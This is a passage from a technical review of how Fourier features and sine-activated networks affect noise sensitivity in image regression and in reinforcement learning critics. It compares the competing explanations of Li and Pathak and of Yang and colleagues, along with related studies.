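In the scan tasks, the network was trained on indirect measurements of the values it had to learn. A CT scanner measures the total density along lines through the body, so the loss compared 20 sets of these totals with totals computed from the network's output. For MRI, the training data were about 13% of the Fourier coefficients of a brain volume. Such measurements miss some frequencies altogether, and training cannot correct errors there. The network's kernel determines its output at those frequencies, so the choice of frequency scale is partly an assumption about the missing detail.

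### Too blurred or too grainy

In another experiment, Tancik and colleagues varied only the frequency scale. When the scale was too low, the pictures were blurred, and the error was about as high on the training points as on the test points. When it was too high, the pictures were grainy because the networks overfitted, as they had in the tests with one input. The best scale was 10 for photographs, 14 for text, which has sharper edges, and 4 and 5 for the two kinds of CT image.

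None of these tasks had input noise, since a pixel's coordinates are exact, but the grainy pictures are indirect evidence of how such noise would affect the network. Each test pixel was next to a training pixel, so a network that was right on the training pixels and wrong on the test pixels changed its output sharply over a short distance. An input error of one pixel could then produce a wrong colour even in clear sky. With a well-chosen scale, a network given the same error would mostly return the neighbouring pixel's colour, which in clear sky is nearly the same.

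### Sines in every layer

Sitzmann, Martel and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions*, replaced the ReLU with a sine in every hidden layer and called the result a sinusoidal representation network, or SIREN. Its first layer computes $\sin(\omega_0Wx+b)$, where the factor $\omega_0$ plays much the same role as the frequency scale. Setting $\omega_0=30$ worked well in all their applications.

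A sine of a sine contains new frequencies, so the starting weights must be chosen carefully. Sitzmann and colleagues found that a sine layer roughly preserves the frequencies in its input as long as the values passed to the sine stay between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. They chose starting weights that give these values a standard deviation of 1, which keeps them outside that range less than 0.2% of the time. Networks with carelessly chosen weights learned slowly and fitted poorly.

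On a video of 300 frames, SIREN scored close to 30 decibels, about 5 more than a ReLU network. On a single photograph, SIREN and a ReLU network with positional encoding both reproduced the pixel values accurately, but only SIREN also reproduced the image's derivatives. The derivative of a sine is a shifted sine, so the derivative of a SIREN is also a SIREN. Sitzmann and colleagues also trained the network on only an image's gradients and recovered the image.

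Two networks can therefore fit the same pixels equally well but have different slopes, and so differ in their sensitivity to input noise. Accuracy on clean inputs does not measure this difference. A network that also matches the image's slopes is exactly as sensitive as the image, while one with the wrong slopes may be more or less sensitive.

### Noisy targets

Jeong and Han (2024), in *Robust Fourier Neural Networks*, tested how Fourier networks cope with target noise, using a function of one input between −1 and 1:

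$$f(\theta)=0.5\cos(5\pi\theta)+0.8\cos(29\pi\theta)+0.3\sin(61\pi\theta)$$

They sampled the signal at about 10,000 evenly spaced points and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the targets. The signal's own standard deviation is 0.7. The networks received sines and cosines with positive and negative frequencies up to about $100\pi$ in magnitude, roughly 400 features in total.

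In the ordinary design, a dense layer follows the features, and each of its neurons combines all of them. Jeong and Han instead put a diagonal layer after the features, which multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a single weight $w_i$. The smallest version of their network is

$$\hat f=\sum_i c_i\max(0,w_ix_i)$$

The extra weight looks redundant, because only the product $a_i=c_iw_i$ affects the output. It does change the speed of learning, though. Leaving out the ReLU for simplicity, one small step of gradient descent changes the product by

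$$\Delta a_i\approx-\eta\,(c_i^2+w_i^2)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

If $c_i$ and $w_i$ are equal, a coefficient of 0.5 changes 50 times as fast as one of 0.01 under the same gradient. Coefficients that start to grow therefore grow faster, while the rest stay near zero. This favours a function made of a few strong waves over one that, like random noise, contains a little of every frequency.

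Jeong and Han prove a related result for training in two stages, with the diagonal layer trained first. Each diagonal weight approaches a value proportional to the amount of its corresponding wave in the target, so it approaches zero if that wave is absent. The proof requires a fresh batch of examples at every step and a target that lacks about half of the possible waves.

The network with a dense layer learned quickly at first, but its error later rose as it fitted the noise, and it used nearly all its frequencies. The networks with a diagonal layer ended with lower errors and used few frequencies, including the three correct ones. Two-stage training selected the frequencies more cleanly, but training both layers together gave the lower error. The diagonal layer also helped when the target applied a different nonlinear function to each wave, and when the data were Google Trends search statistics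 with added noise.

These tests suited the method because the artificial targets contained three main frequencies, all included in the features. Jeong and Han also compared Fourier networks only with each other, so their results do not show how a ReLU network on the raw input would handle the same noise.

As with the slow wave and its ripple, recovering $f$ from noisy targets does not protect against noisy inputs. Gaussian input noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would change the output by 0.54 (root-mean-square), more than the target noise of 0.4.

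*Fourier Feature Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Elasto-Plastic Analysis of Geomaterials* (2026) compares Fourier features with raw inputs in networks that predict how materials such as soil deform under load. The noise was again in the training targets, but much weaker, at 0.5% to 2% of each quantity's standard deviation. Neither network's average error rose steadily with the noise. For some of the strains, the raw-input network's error jumped at 1.5% noise, while the Fourier network's error stayed flat. Since the jump came at one intermediate noise level, it is better evidence of unstable training than of a general weakness to noise.

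### Ripples in the output

In *Robustifying Fourier Features Embeddings for Implicit Neural Representations*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use "noise" in a different sense, to mean unwanted ripples and grain in the network's output. They added no random errors to inputs or targets, and the noise persisted even at the best frequency scale they could find.

Ma and colleagues suspect the cause is the limited number of waves. A sharp edge contains infinitely many frequencies, so a finite set of waves can only approximate it, leaving ripples in the flat areas beside it. They illustrated this with a ReLU network on Fourier features, which fitted a narrow spike well but fluctuated where the function should have been flat. *Characteristic Based Physics Informed Neural Networks for Advection Equations* (2026) mentions similar artefacts as a risk of too large a frequency scale.

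The remedy is a filter that depends on position. The filter is a small ReLU network without bias terms that takes all the features as input and returns a multiplier for each one. It can switch off high-frequency features in flat areas and keep them near edges. Because the multipliers are computed from the same features, the filtered features also contain sums and differences of the original frequencies. The filter had three layers, each with as many units as there are features, and a search procedure adjusted its learning rate during training.

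The table compares the designs on 512 by 768 pixel photographs, view synthesis with eight-layer networks, and 3D shapes. The shape score is an average distance between the true and learned surfaces, so lower is better.

| Design | Photographs (decibels) | View synthesis (decibels) | 3D shapes (distance, millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional encoding | 25.67 | 31.06 | 1.84 |
| Positional encoding with filter | 40.96 | 31.45 | 1.79 |
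| Random Fourier features | 26.58 | 30.18 | 1.85 |
| Random Fourier features with filter | 36.63 | 30.70 | 1.79 |
| SIREN | 30.90 | 25.52 | 1.83 |

The gain on photographs is very large, and the other gains are small. For positional encoding, the filter reduced the typical pixel error from about 5% of the brightness range to under 1%. Almost all of the gain came from the filter, since leaving out the learning-rate search lowered the score by only about half a decibel. Extra capacity does not explain the gain either, because when Ma and colleagues added layers to an ordinary Fourier network on smaller images, it never matched the filtered one, even with 12 layers. The filter also kept the score of random features stable at high frequency scales, where the score fell quickly without it.

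SIREN beat both unfiltered designs on photographs but did much worse in view synthesis. Ma and colleagues had to adapt it to that task and kept the settings its inventors recommended, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

The filter could make the network more or less sensitive to input noise. A ripple with an amplitude of 0.01 at 50 cycles per unit adds slopes of up to 3.1, half the steepest slope of a wave with an amplitude of 1 at one cycle per unit. Removing such ripples should make the network's output steadier in flat areas. But the filter also adds frequencies up to twice the original maximum, and its multipliers change when the input is wrong. Ma and colleagues used exact coordinates throughout, so they did not measure which effect is larger.

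### Noisy inputs

In *Comparing Spectral Bias and Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Kammonen, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on handwritten digits in two ways, then added noise to the inputs of the trained networks. Each classifier consisted of ten networks, one per digit. Each network was a weighted sum of 1,024 cosines of the 784 pixels and had about 800,000 adjustable parameters.

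One classifier learned by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from small batches of examples. The other used adaptive random Fourier features. This method proposes random changes to the frequencies, fits the amplitudes by least squares, and tends to keep frequencies with large amplitudes. It aims to draw each frequency with probability proportional to its strength in the target function.

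Kammonen and colleagues first compared the two methods on a function of one input with a very steep step in the middle. Their measure of spectral bias is

$$\frac{E_{\text{high}}-E_{\text{low}}}{E_{\text{high}}+E_{\text{low}}}$$

where $E_{\text{high}}$ and $E_{\text{low}}$ are the errors above and below a cut-off frequency that splits the target's variation in half. The measure stayed near 1 under gradient descent, so nearly all the remaining error was at high frequencies. With the adaptive method it approached 0. Both networks were made of cosines, so using waves is not enough to remove the bias if training does not find the right frequencies.

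The two digit classifiers were trained to the same accuracy on clean images, then tested on images with added Gaussian noise. The paper calls this an adversarial attack, although the noise was random, and leaves more deliberate attacks to later work.

| Noisy pixels | Training stopped using | More accurate as noise grew |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Clean images | Adaptive Fourier features |
| All 784 | Clean images | Gradient descent |
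| All 784 | Images with the same noise | Adaptive Fourier features |

The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10. The third result has a practical limitation, because the best time to stop training was different for each noise level. A user would have to know before training how noisy the images will be.

The reversal between the first two tests is hard to explain by the amount of noise alone. If a cosine's weights are spread evenly over the pixels, noise on 50 random pixels shifts its argument about a quarter as far as the same noise on all 784, so the 50-pixel test should resemble the full test at a quarter of the noise level. The reversal could occur because the adaptive classifier handles weak noise better and strong noise worse, or because the two methods spread their weights differently over the pixels. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

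These results also don't establish whether Fourier features are more sensitive to noise than raw inputs, because both classifiers used cosines. However, they show that two networks with the same structure and the same accuracy on clean inputs can respond differently to noise, and that which network is more robust can depend on the kind of noise.

The more recent *Persistence Positional Encoding* (Heo, Kim and Yoo, 2026) does compare Fourier features with raw inputs. The data are persistence diagrams, which summarise the shape of a set of points as a list of number pairs. Each pair records the scales at which a feature such as a loop appears and disappears. One design passes the pairs through fixed random Fourier features, and the other passes them through a small trainable two-layer network. Both then use the same Transformer, which processes the whole list at once.

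Heo and colleagues randomly replaced up to 35% of the coordinate points in a collection of 5,000 simulated point patterns in five classes. The Fourier design was more accurate than the other design at every noise level, but its lead fell from 25.8 percentage points without noise to an average of 6.5 with noise. Noise therefore reduced its accuracy by about 19 points more on average, making it the more fragile design by that measure. But someone choosing a network for noisy data should care mainly about accuracy on such data, and by that measure the Fourier design is more robust.

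The plain design also had less accuracy to lose, so the larger fall may not be due to the steepness of the Fourier features. Replacing a point also differs from measuring it with a small error, because a replaced point contains no trace of its old position. The best response is to ignore it, and responding more smoothly to small errors would hardly help. Sensor noise usually shifts every reading slightly, which is closer to the test with 784 noisy pixels.

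### Beyond a few exact coordinates

Image regression is a good way to test what the frequency scale does, because experimenters can change the scale alone, know the correct output everywhere, and can see whether the result is blurred or grainy. The experiments by Tancik and colleagues are therefore strong evidence that the scale itself causes both the blurring and the graininess.

The best values do not carry over to tasks with many inputs, however, because the distances between data points differ. At a scale of 10, the similarity between two points falls to one half at a distance of 0.019, regardless of the number of inputs. In the image task, that distance is about five times the gap between neighbouring training pixels. If a million random points fill a space of 30 inputs, each running from 0 to 1, a typical point's nearest neighbour is roughly 1 unit away. A scale of 10 would leave every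 point isolated, and a similarity of one half at that distance requires a scale of about 0.19. The right scale also depends on how the data cluster, because real measurements rarely fill the space evenly. For example, a walking robot's joints move together.

Heo and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training the frequencies of Fourier features with two inputs. This fits the earlier contrast between image tasks and reinforcement learning with many inputs.

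In all these experiments, an error in one output also does not affect the others. A wrong pixel prediction does not change the next pixel's coordinates, and misclassifying a digit does not change the next image. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, errors can spread through the bootstrapped targets. When a trained policy controls a robot, a wrong action changes what the sensors measure next. The robot may correct the error at the next step, or it may move into states that the training data barely covered.

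## Reinforcement learning runs: do Fourier features fit more signal or less noise?

Li and Pathak ran nearly the same experiment as Yang and colleagues, and both groups built on the same published code. Each group put a layer of learned Fourier features at the front of a soft actor-critic agent, trained it on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and found that it usually learned faster than an agent with ordinary ReLU networks. Li and Pathak think the features help because ordinary critics fit too much of the noise in their bootstrapped targets, whereas Yang and colleagues think they help because ordinary critics fit too little of the true value function.

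### The case for less noise

Li and Pathak list three sources of error in the targets: random transitions, random sampling from the replay buffer, and changes in the network's output at one state when it trains on another. Bootstrapping can compound these errors.

They demonstrated this feedback in a grid of 256 squares, small enough to compute the true values exactly. They trained the networks by fitted Q-iteration, which computes a full set of targets, fits the network to them, and repeats. The true values averaged about 15. The ordinary network's estimates and targets climbed to many times that, while the agent's return dropped. Taking more gradient steps per round made this runaway growth more likely. With Fourier features, the estimates either settled near the true values or rose much less.

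In the main experiments, the Fourier agents had 1,024 features and two hidden layers, and the ordinary agents had three hidden layers and about the same number of weights. All other settings had already been tuned for ordinary networks, which should have favoured the ordinary agents. Over five runs per task, the Fourier agents did clearly better on six of the eight tasks and slightly better on the other two.

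The Fourier agents kept more of their performance in Li and Pathak's target-noise test, which added noise with a standard deviation of up to 30. That is severe because rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1 per step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the discounted rewards cannot add up to more than 100.

Removing the target network is a harsher test, because the critic is then trained toward its own latest predictions. The ordinary agents did not learn any of the tasks Li and Pathak tried. The Fourier agents still learned well, except on the humanoid. Li and Pathak attribute this exception to the humanoid's many inputs, but a four-legged body has slightly more. On a task in which that body walks, the Fourier agents learned faster without a target network than with one, because new information no longer had to pass through a delayed copy of the critic.

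Other forms of regularisation, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also improved learning on most tasks. That is some evidence for this explanation, because neither is a way to learn high frequencies sooner. But weight decay made learning worse on two tasks, perhaps because it pulls all values towards zero along with the noise.

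The added noise is easier to filter out than the critic's own errors, which it is meant to imitate. It is independent at every update, so it averages out over many updates and contains all frequencies equally. The critic's errors last from one update to the next and are similar at neighbouring states, so much of their strength may lie at the same low frequencies as the true values. Li and Pathak acknowledge that their method cannot help when noise and signal have similar frequencies. The test shows that these networks can filter target noise, but not that such noise was limiting the performance of the ordinary agents.

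### The case for more signal

Yang and colleagues start from a toy decision problem with a single state variable between 0 and 1. The reward is the state itself. Each of the two actions maps the state to a new one through a random zigzag function with ten turning points. The value function is jagged because each further step ahead passes the state through a zigzag again.

A simpler case shows how this raises the frequency. Suppose there is one action, which moves a state $s$ in the left half of the interval to $2s$ and a state in the right half to $2-2s$. If the reward is $\cos(2\pi s)$, then the reward after $t$ steps, as a function of the starting state, is $\cos(2\pi\,2^t s)$. The value function is therefore

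$$V(s)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\cos(2\pi\,2^t s)$$

With a discount factor of 0.1, the wave of frequency 8 has an amplitude of only 0.001. With 0.99, its amplitude is 0.97, and even the wave of frequency 1,024 has an amplitude of 0.90. Yang and colleagues averaged over many random problems and found the same trend. The value function gained high frequencies as they lengthened the horizon or raised the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99.

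An ordinary network with four layers of 400 neurons fitted this value function badly after 400 epochs, or passes through the data. The fit was still poor when Yang and colleagues trained the network directly on the true values, so bootstrapping was not the cause. A 12-layer version also failed, so the problem was not that the network was too small. Training the original network for 2,000 epochs worked, which took about 20,000 gradient steps at ten batches per epoch. With Fourier features, 400 epochs, or about 4,000 steps, were enough for a near-perfect fit.

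Li and Pathak found the same weakness in their lava maze, where a large frequency scale fixed it. They suggest large scales for such grids and for models that predict a robot's next state, which can change abruptly when a foot hits the ground. Both groups agree that ordinary networks can underfit a value function, but disagree about whether this is the main problem in the control tasks.

The zigzag dynamics are an extreme case, because a single action can carry the state across the whole interval. A robot's state changes little in one control step, but high frequencies can still build up if neighbouring states drift apart. If the distance between two states grows by 5% per step, it is 131 times as large after 100 steps, when rewards still count for 37% of their full weight. But many robot motions pull neighbouring states together, and Yang and colleagues computed the spectrum only for the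 toy problem.

Their best evidence from the control tasks is that Fourier agents needed fewer updates. A Fourier agent matched an ordinary one with a quarter of the updates on a two-legged walker and a sixth on a four-legged runner, where training took 32% less time. If ordinary critics run out of updates before they learn the fine detail, a network that learns it sooner should need fewer updates.

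That argument also predicts that ordinary agents should improve with more updates. They did on the walker, but on the running quadruped, more updates made their performance collapse. If the critic had only needed more time to fit its targets, the extra updates should not have caused a collapse, so this result fits the noise explanation better, at least on that task.

Yang and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions with the agents' actual returns. The Fourier critics were more accurate, especially early in training. That early advantage could come from less underfitting, since the critic has had few updates, or from less overfitting, since it has little data. In their caption, they say the features reduce variance, which is error due to the particular sample of data. That explanation is closer to Li and Pathak's account than to their own.

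### Results that both explanations can claim

Li and Pathak found that agents with Fourier features only in the critic did as well as agents with them in both networks, while agents with them only in the actor did about as badly as agents without them. Yang and colleagues report the same. This result would occur whether the features help the critic filter noise or fit more detail.

Both groups also trained without a target network. Yang and colleagues report only minor losses on seven of the eight tasks in their main text, but their appendix shows that the Fourier agents kept their full performance on two tasks, did worse but still learned on three, and failed on the other three. Ordinary agents failed on all eight. Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the Fourier network's narrower kernel, which limits how much an update at one state disturbs the values of others, whereas Li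 and Pathak attribute it to a wider kernel, which smooths the targets.

The two groups' results differ a little more on image-based tasks. Both groups applied the Fourier layer to each pixel's colours separately, so the frequencies describe changes in colour, not spatial detail. Li and Pathak found even larger gains on four image-based tasks than with joint angles and speeds as inputs. Yang and colleagues used a different base algorithm and found about the same average performance as with an ordinary image network, but less variation between runs.

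Li and Pathak tested their explanation with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy method that relies less on bootstrapped predictions. If Fourier features help by filtering bootstrap noise, they should help less here. On four tasks they gave no consistent gain. The best arrangement, with Fourier features in the critic only, matched ordinary networks on three tasks and beat them on one. This fits the prediction, but it is also consistent with Fourier features helping by fitting more signal, because PPO depends less on the critic's accuracy, whatever the source of the error.

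### The scales that worked best

In both studies, the best Fourier features started with slow waves, though they should have started with fast ones if ordinary critics lack high frequencies. The main text of Li and Pathak gives starting scales of 0.01 for most tasks and 0.001 for three, while their table of settings gives 0.003 for one task and 0.001 for the others. The best values that Yang and colleagues list are even smaller once both are in the same units, using $\sigma=\beta/2d$ for a critic with $d$ inputs.

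| Task | Critic inputs | Best $\beta$, Yang and colleagues | Equivalent $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 7 | 0.003 | 0.00021 |
| Cheetah | 23 | 0.001 | 0.000022 |
| Humanoid | 88 | 0.001 | 0.0000057 |
| Quadruped, walking | 90 | 0.0003 | 0.0000017 |

Yang and colleagues, who blame underfitting, therefore started their control runs with lower frequencies than Li and Pathak, who want to filter noise. Their scales were 5 to 600 times smaller than even Li and Pathak's smallest, so every sine was nearly constant at the start of training. In the toy problem, however, Yang and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 1 to 5 and got sharper detail from the larger ones, and they used 10 for Mountain Car. Their underfitting explanation thus comes from experiments at much larger scales than their control results.

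This looks like strong evidence for the noise explanation, but the features are trainable, and tiny weights can grow quickly. In its first steps, the optimiser Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.0001 in Li and Pathak's runs. At that rate, one step would change a weight in the walking quadruped's critic by about 30 times its starting spread. With a starting scale of 0.001, a change as large as the scale itself would take about ten steps. The starting scale therefore doesn't determine how fast the waves oscillate later, and finding that out requires measuring the trained weights. Even so, Yang and colleagues found that performance varied with the starting scale, and Li and Pathak found that it fell as they increased the scale.

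### A theorem that recommends the opposite

The success of small scales is hard to reconcile with a theorem in Li and Pathak's appendix about whether repeated updates bring the critic closer to the true values. An update is a contraction if it always reduces the largest error by at least some fixed factor, so repeating it leads to the correct answer from any starting point.

The proof builds on earlier work by Achiam and colleagues, who gave two conditions in terms of the neural tangent kernel $K$. One requires a small learning rate. If every state-action pair appears equally often in the replay buffer, the other is

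$$(1+\gamma)\sum_{j\neq i}|K_{ij}|\le(1-\gamma)K_{ii}$$

The left side measures how much updates at all the other pairs disturb the value of pair $i$, and the right side measures how much an update at $i$ corrects it. With $\gamma=0.99$, the correction must be 199 times as large as all the disturbances combined.

A large frequency scale makes the kernel narrow, so the disturbances shrink. Li and Pathak insert the kernel of their two-layer Fourier network and find that the condition holds if

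$$\sigma^2\ge\frac1\delta\log\frac{N(1+\gamma)(2-\delta)}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

for $N+1$ pairs on a sphere, where the cosine of the angle between any two is below $1-\delta$. For 36 points spaced ten degrees apart on a circle, this requires a $\sigma$ of about 24. Since the formula leaves out the factor $2\pi$, that corresponds to 3.8 in their actual layer, nearly 4,000 times the scale of 0.001 that worked well in practice.

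At a scale this large, the network behaves almost like a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. Q-learning with a table is known to converge, and the theorem recovers that result. But a table provides no information about states the agent has not visited, and an agent with continuous joint angles almost never visits exactly the same state twice.

Li and Pathak give similar reasons for the mismatch. The theorem assumes that the replay buffer contains every possible transition, which is impossible when states are continuous, and it ignores the randomness of small training batches. A contraction can also converge slowly. If each update multiplies the error by 0.99, halving it takes 69 updates. An agent that generalises well may learn much faster, even without a guarantee of convergence.

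Yang and colleagues cite the same conditions to explain why their agents were stable without a target network. Their argument depends on a narrow kernel, but the initial frequencies in their control agents were far too low to produce one. The theorem supports neither account of the control tasks, though it does explain why a narrow kernel can stabilise small problems in which the data cover every state.

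### Bootstrapping changes the order of learning

Bootstrapped targets change with the network's predictions. In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) worked out how this affects the order of learning.

They begin with a table of values $V$ and no network. Let $R$ be the list of expected rewards and $P$ the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Bootstrapped learning then changes the values at the rate

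$$\frac{dV}{dt}=R-(I-\gamma P)V$$

If an error pattern is an eigenvector of $P$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, it shrinks at the rate $1-\gamma\lambda$. An error that is the same in every state has $\lambda=1$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ it shrinks at a rate of 0.01. When every value is too high by 10, every target is too high by 9.9, so each update is based on a difference of only 0.1. An error that changes sign at every step has $\lambda=-1$ and shrinks at a rate of 1.99, 199 times as fast.

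Spectral bias pulls the other way. To see how the two combine, take 100 states arranged in a ring, with an agent that steps left or right at random, and a network whose kernel has eigenvalue $1/k^2$ for a wave of frequency $k$. Waves around the ring are eigenvectors of both matrices, so the learning rate is the product

$$\frac{1-\gamma\cos(2\pi k/100)}{k^2}$$

With fixed targets, frequency 10 would take 100 times as long to learn as frequency 1, but with bootstrapped targets and $\gamma=0.99$ it takes only six times as long. For frequency 50, the highest the ring can represent, the ratio falls from 2,500 to 15. The gap narrows mainly because bootstrapping slows the learning of low frequencies. Frequency 1 takes 84 times as long to learn as it would with fixed targets.

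The calculation helps explain an odd result in Yang and colleagues' toy problem. With a target network, their Fourier network learned the detailed shape of the value function but remained off by a large constant, an error that disappeared without the target network. Bootstrapping corrects a constant error more slowly than any other, and the target network, being a delayed copy, slows the correction further.

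It also complicates both explanations. Ordinary critics may learn non-smooth detail early, before the overall level of the values is right, so the underfitting that Yang and colleagues saw with fixed targets could be milder with bootstrapped ones. A smoother network is also only a partial answer because, as Lyle and colleagues point out, the smooth parts of the value function, which a wide kernel generalises best, enter the targets late. Early in training, the network therefore lacks the information it needs to generalise correctly.

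"Smooth" here means that the value changes little between a state and the next one the agent is likely to reach. This is the same as low frequency on the ring, where each step is short, but not in the zigzag problem, where the next state can be far away.

Lyle and colleagues tested the theory on agents that play Atari games. They applied a single training step at one state and recorded how the predictions changed at others. After training on games with frequent rewards, an update at one state affected others less than it had in an untrained network, so the critic had become more like a lookup table. This did not happen in agents trained without rewards, which had no fast-changing values to fit.

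To undo the effect, they trained a fresh network to copy the finished one, so that it was never trained on the rough early targets. When they added Gaussian noise to the game images, the fresh network's choice of action changed less often than the original's. Copying the actions gave more stable choices than copying the values, and nearly preserved the original agent's score in three of four games. The experiment used ordinary networks and real input noise, and its results suggest that bootstrapped training by itself can make a policy more sensitive to its inputs.

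### Fixed features and on-policy gains

In *Fourier Features in Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, Brellmann, Filliat and Frehse (2023) used the fixed cosines of Konidaris and colleagues, which have whole-number frequencies, as inputs to a ReLU network. Because the number of cosines grows rapidly with the number of state variables, they also tried a smaller set in which each cosine depends on only one variable. For a state with 60 variables and frequencies from 0 to 7, the smaller set needs 480 features instead of $8^{60}$.

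Ordinary networks still underfitted a version of the zigzag problem with only two turning points, even with four layers of 4,096 neurons. Fourier features improved the fit and the agent's return. In four small control tasks with a deep Q-network, which learns values and has no separate actor, the features sped up learning in three and did no harm in the fourth. On Mountain Car, the ordinary network never found the best policy.

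Brellmann and colleagues' on-policy results contradict those of Li and Pathak. With PPO, the light features clearly beat raw inputs on every continuous task, including one with a four-legged body and 60 measurements. If this holds up, filtering bootstrap noise cannot be the only benefit. But Brellmann and colleagues retuned the learning rate for the Fourier networks and kept published settings for the ordinary PPO agents, so some of the gain may come from tuning. Li and Pathak used the baseline's settings for both. Their features also differed in that they were random, trainable and initialized to vary very slowly with the input.

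That last difference may matter a great deal. When Brellmann and colleagues tried fixed *random* Fourier features on Mountain Car and the pole-balancing task CartPole, the agents did worse than with raw inputs, despite an extensive search for good settings. On CartPole, 88% of the neurons they examined never became active with random features, compared with 7% with raw inputs and none with the regular cosines. A random draw may miss the slow waves along each variable that an evenly spaced set always includes.

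Brellmann and colleagues also examined the networks' internals, and some of their findings support Yang and colleagues. With Fourier features, updates at different states interfered less with each other. On CartPole, the average alignment between the gradients of two examples fell from 0.22 to 0.05. The effective rank of the last hidden layer, meaning the number of directions that capture 99% of its variation, was higher with Fourier features on all four small tasks.

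Effective rank is a poor guide to who is right, though, because Fourier features have helped both when they raised it and when they lowered it. In their small grid, Li and Pathak found a much lower effective rank with Fourier features than without, and the ordinary network, which had the higher rank, blew up. They take this as evidence that underfitting did not cause the blow-up. Yang and colleagues reply that a lower rank does not mean a smoother function, because a few directions can oscillate quickly.

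Brellmann and colleagues also made a measurement that bears on input noise. They searched 300,000 state-action pairs for the steepest slope of the value network, and the steepest slope they found was gentler with Fourier features on three of the four tasks. For the light features, adding higher frequencies made it gentler still on at least three tasks. These results suggest that access to high frequencies does not always make a network steeper. A network with suitable features may not need the large weights that an ordinary network uses to produce sharp changes. Still, a gentler value function does not guarantee steadier actions, because the agent picks the action with the highest value, and a tiny error can change its choice when two values are close.

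### Targets that keep changing

A third possible explanation, largely separate from noise and fine detail, is that Fourier features may help networks keep their plasticity, the ability to fit new targets. Networks that train on changing data tend to lose this ability, and an agent's targets change throughout training. Lewandowski, Schuurmans and Machado (2024), in *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features*, trace part of this loss to neurons that become permanently inactive or always active. They replace the ReLU in every layer with a sine and a cosine of the same weighted sum. Where one is flat, the other is steep, so at least one always passes on a useful gradient. Around any point, at least one also stays within about 0.05 of a straight line for a quarter of a cycle.

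These networks could still memorise all the labels in image collections after the labels were shuffled 100 times. Networks with Fourier features in only the first layer, as in the reinforcement learning studies, gradually lost this ability. The designs of Li and Pathak and of Yang and colleagues therefore probably do not prevent loss of plasticity.

In another experiment, half the training labels were wrong at first, and the share fell to zero over ten stages. The deep Fourier networks sometimes fitted the wrong labels in the first stage and scored poorly on clean test images, then recovered as the labels improved. Without regularisation, they reached high accuracy on the training images but low accuracy on new ones. Sines and cosines alone do not make a network ignore target noise. Li and Pathak attribute the filtering to a small frequency scale, and Lewandowski and colleagues needed a strong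 penalty on the weights to get good results. Lewandowski and colleagues tested mainly on image classification, so their results do not show how much plasticity contributes to the gains in reinforcement learning.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either group's runs in 2025 or 2026, although the two original studies partly replicate each other. More recent papers test related ideas.

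*Beyond ReLU* (2025) feeds Chebyshev polynomials, $T_n(x)=\cos(n\arccos x)$, to a deep Q-network, so the highest degree plays much the same role as the highest frequency in Fourier features. On CartPole, degree 4 worked well and performance collapsed at degree 8. On Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, degree 8 gave the best final policy. The paper combines the two older explanations, arguing that CartPole has a simple value function, so the extra polynomials only fitted noise, while Acrobot needs the detail. This is plausible, but the same returns would appear if degree 8 were unstable on CartPole for some other reason. Confirming the paper's explanation would require measuring how much high-frequency content each true value function has.

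*Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) studies the successor representation, which predicts how often an agent will visit each state, with later visits counting for less. In continuous problems, it has many weak high-frequency components that networks struggle to approximate, and bootstrapping amplifies the resulting errors. If value functions behave the same way, underfitting is itself a source of noise, because the detail that a network fails to fit in one round becomes error in its targets in the next. The paper smooths the target instead of changing the network, by making the agent repeat each action for several steps. This made learning more stable and improved performance, even with discount factors close to 1.

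Fixed random waves also remain in use. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) describes an actor-critic method that samples possible next states from a learned model and averages each wave over them. When the next state is uncertain, the fast waves largely cancel in the average, much as they do in integrated positional encoding. The features therefore lose fine detail, and so does the true value function, because it is also an average over possible next states.

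A more decisive test of the original dispute would be to collect accurate returns from many states of a control task, then train both kinds of critic on them without bootstrapping. If the ordinary critic still did much worse on new states after the usual number of updates, underfitting would be an obstacle on that task. If the gap disappeared, the bootstrapped targets would be the problem. The copying experiments of Lyle and colleagues are close to this test, but they used only ordinary networks.

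### From noisy targets to noisy observations

Li and Pathak's robustness tests had noise only in the targets, and the agents always received exact observations. A critic can average out target noise over many updates, but an actor with a faulty sensor has to choose an action from the reading it has.

The two explanations lead to opposite guesses about the effect of sensor errors. A smooth critic and a detailed one could produce the same learning curves on clean observations, so a robot's designer cannot tell from the curves which one the actor learned from.

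Fourier features gave their full benefit when only the critic had them, so a designer worried about sensor noise can keep an ordinary actor, apparently without slowing learning. Li and Pathak instead suggest separate frequency scales for the two networks, so that the critic resists noise while the policy can "change quickly between nearby states". That could suit a task that needs sharp changes of action, but an imprecise sensor may make a single state look like two nearby ones.

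## Noise tests on trained agents, and measurements inside them

Mavor-Parker and colleagues trained soft actor-critic agents on the eight control tasks that Yang and colleagues had used, then measured two things that a learning curve does not show. They examined the weights inside the sines to see how fast the critic's waves oscillate after training, and then used noisy observations to test how the agents behave with imprecise sensors.

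Their agents used Fourier features only in the critic, where both earlier groups had found the benefit. The critic began with a layer of sines or, for comparison, an equally wide layer of ReLUs, followed by two ReLU layers of 1,024 neurons each. The actor was an ordinary ReLU network in every condition.

### The waves speed up during training

Mavor-Parker and colleagues varied the starting scale $\beta$ on three tasks: a hopping leg, a running two-legged walker and a running quadruped. After training, they calculated $\beta$ from the standard deviation of the weights inside the sines. On the walker, $\beta$ ended near 2 from almost any starting value. A critic that starts with $\beta$ at 0.001, a typical value in Yang and colleagues' runs, would therefore end with sine waves of about 2,000 times the frequency. Sine-only critics and critics of Li and Pathak's design ended at similar scales.

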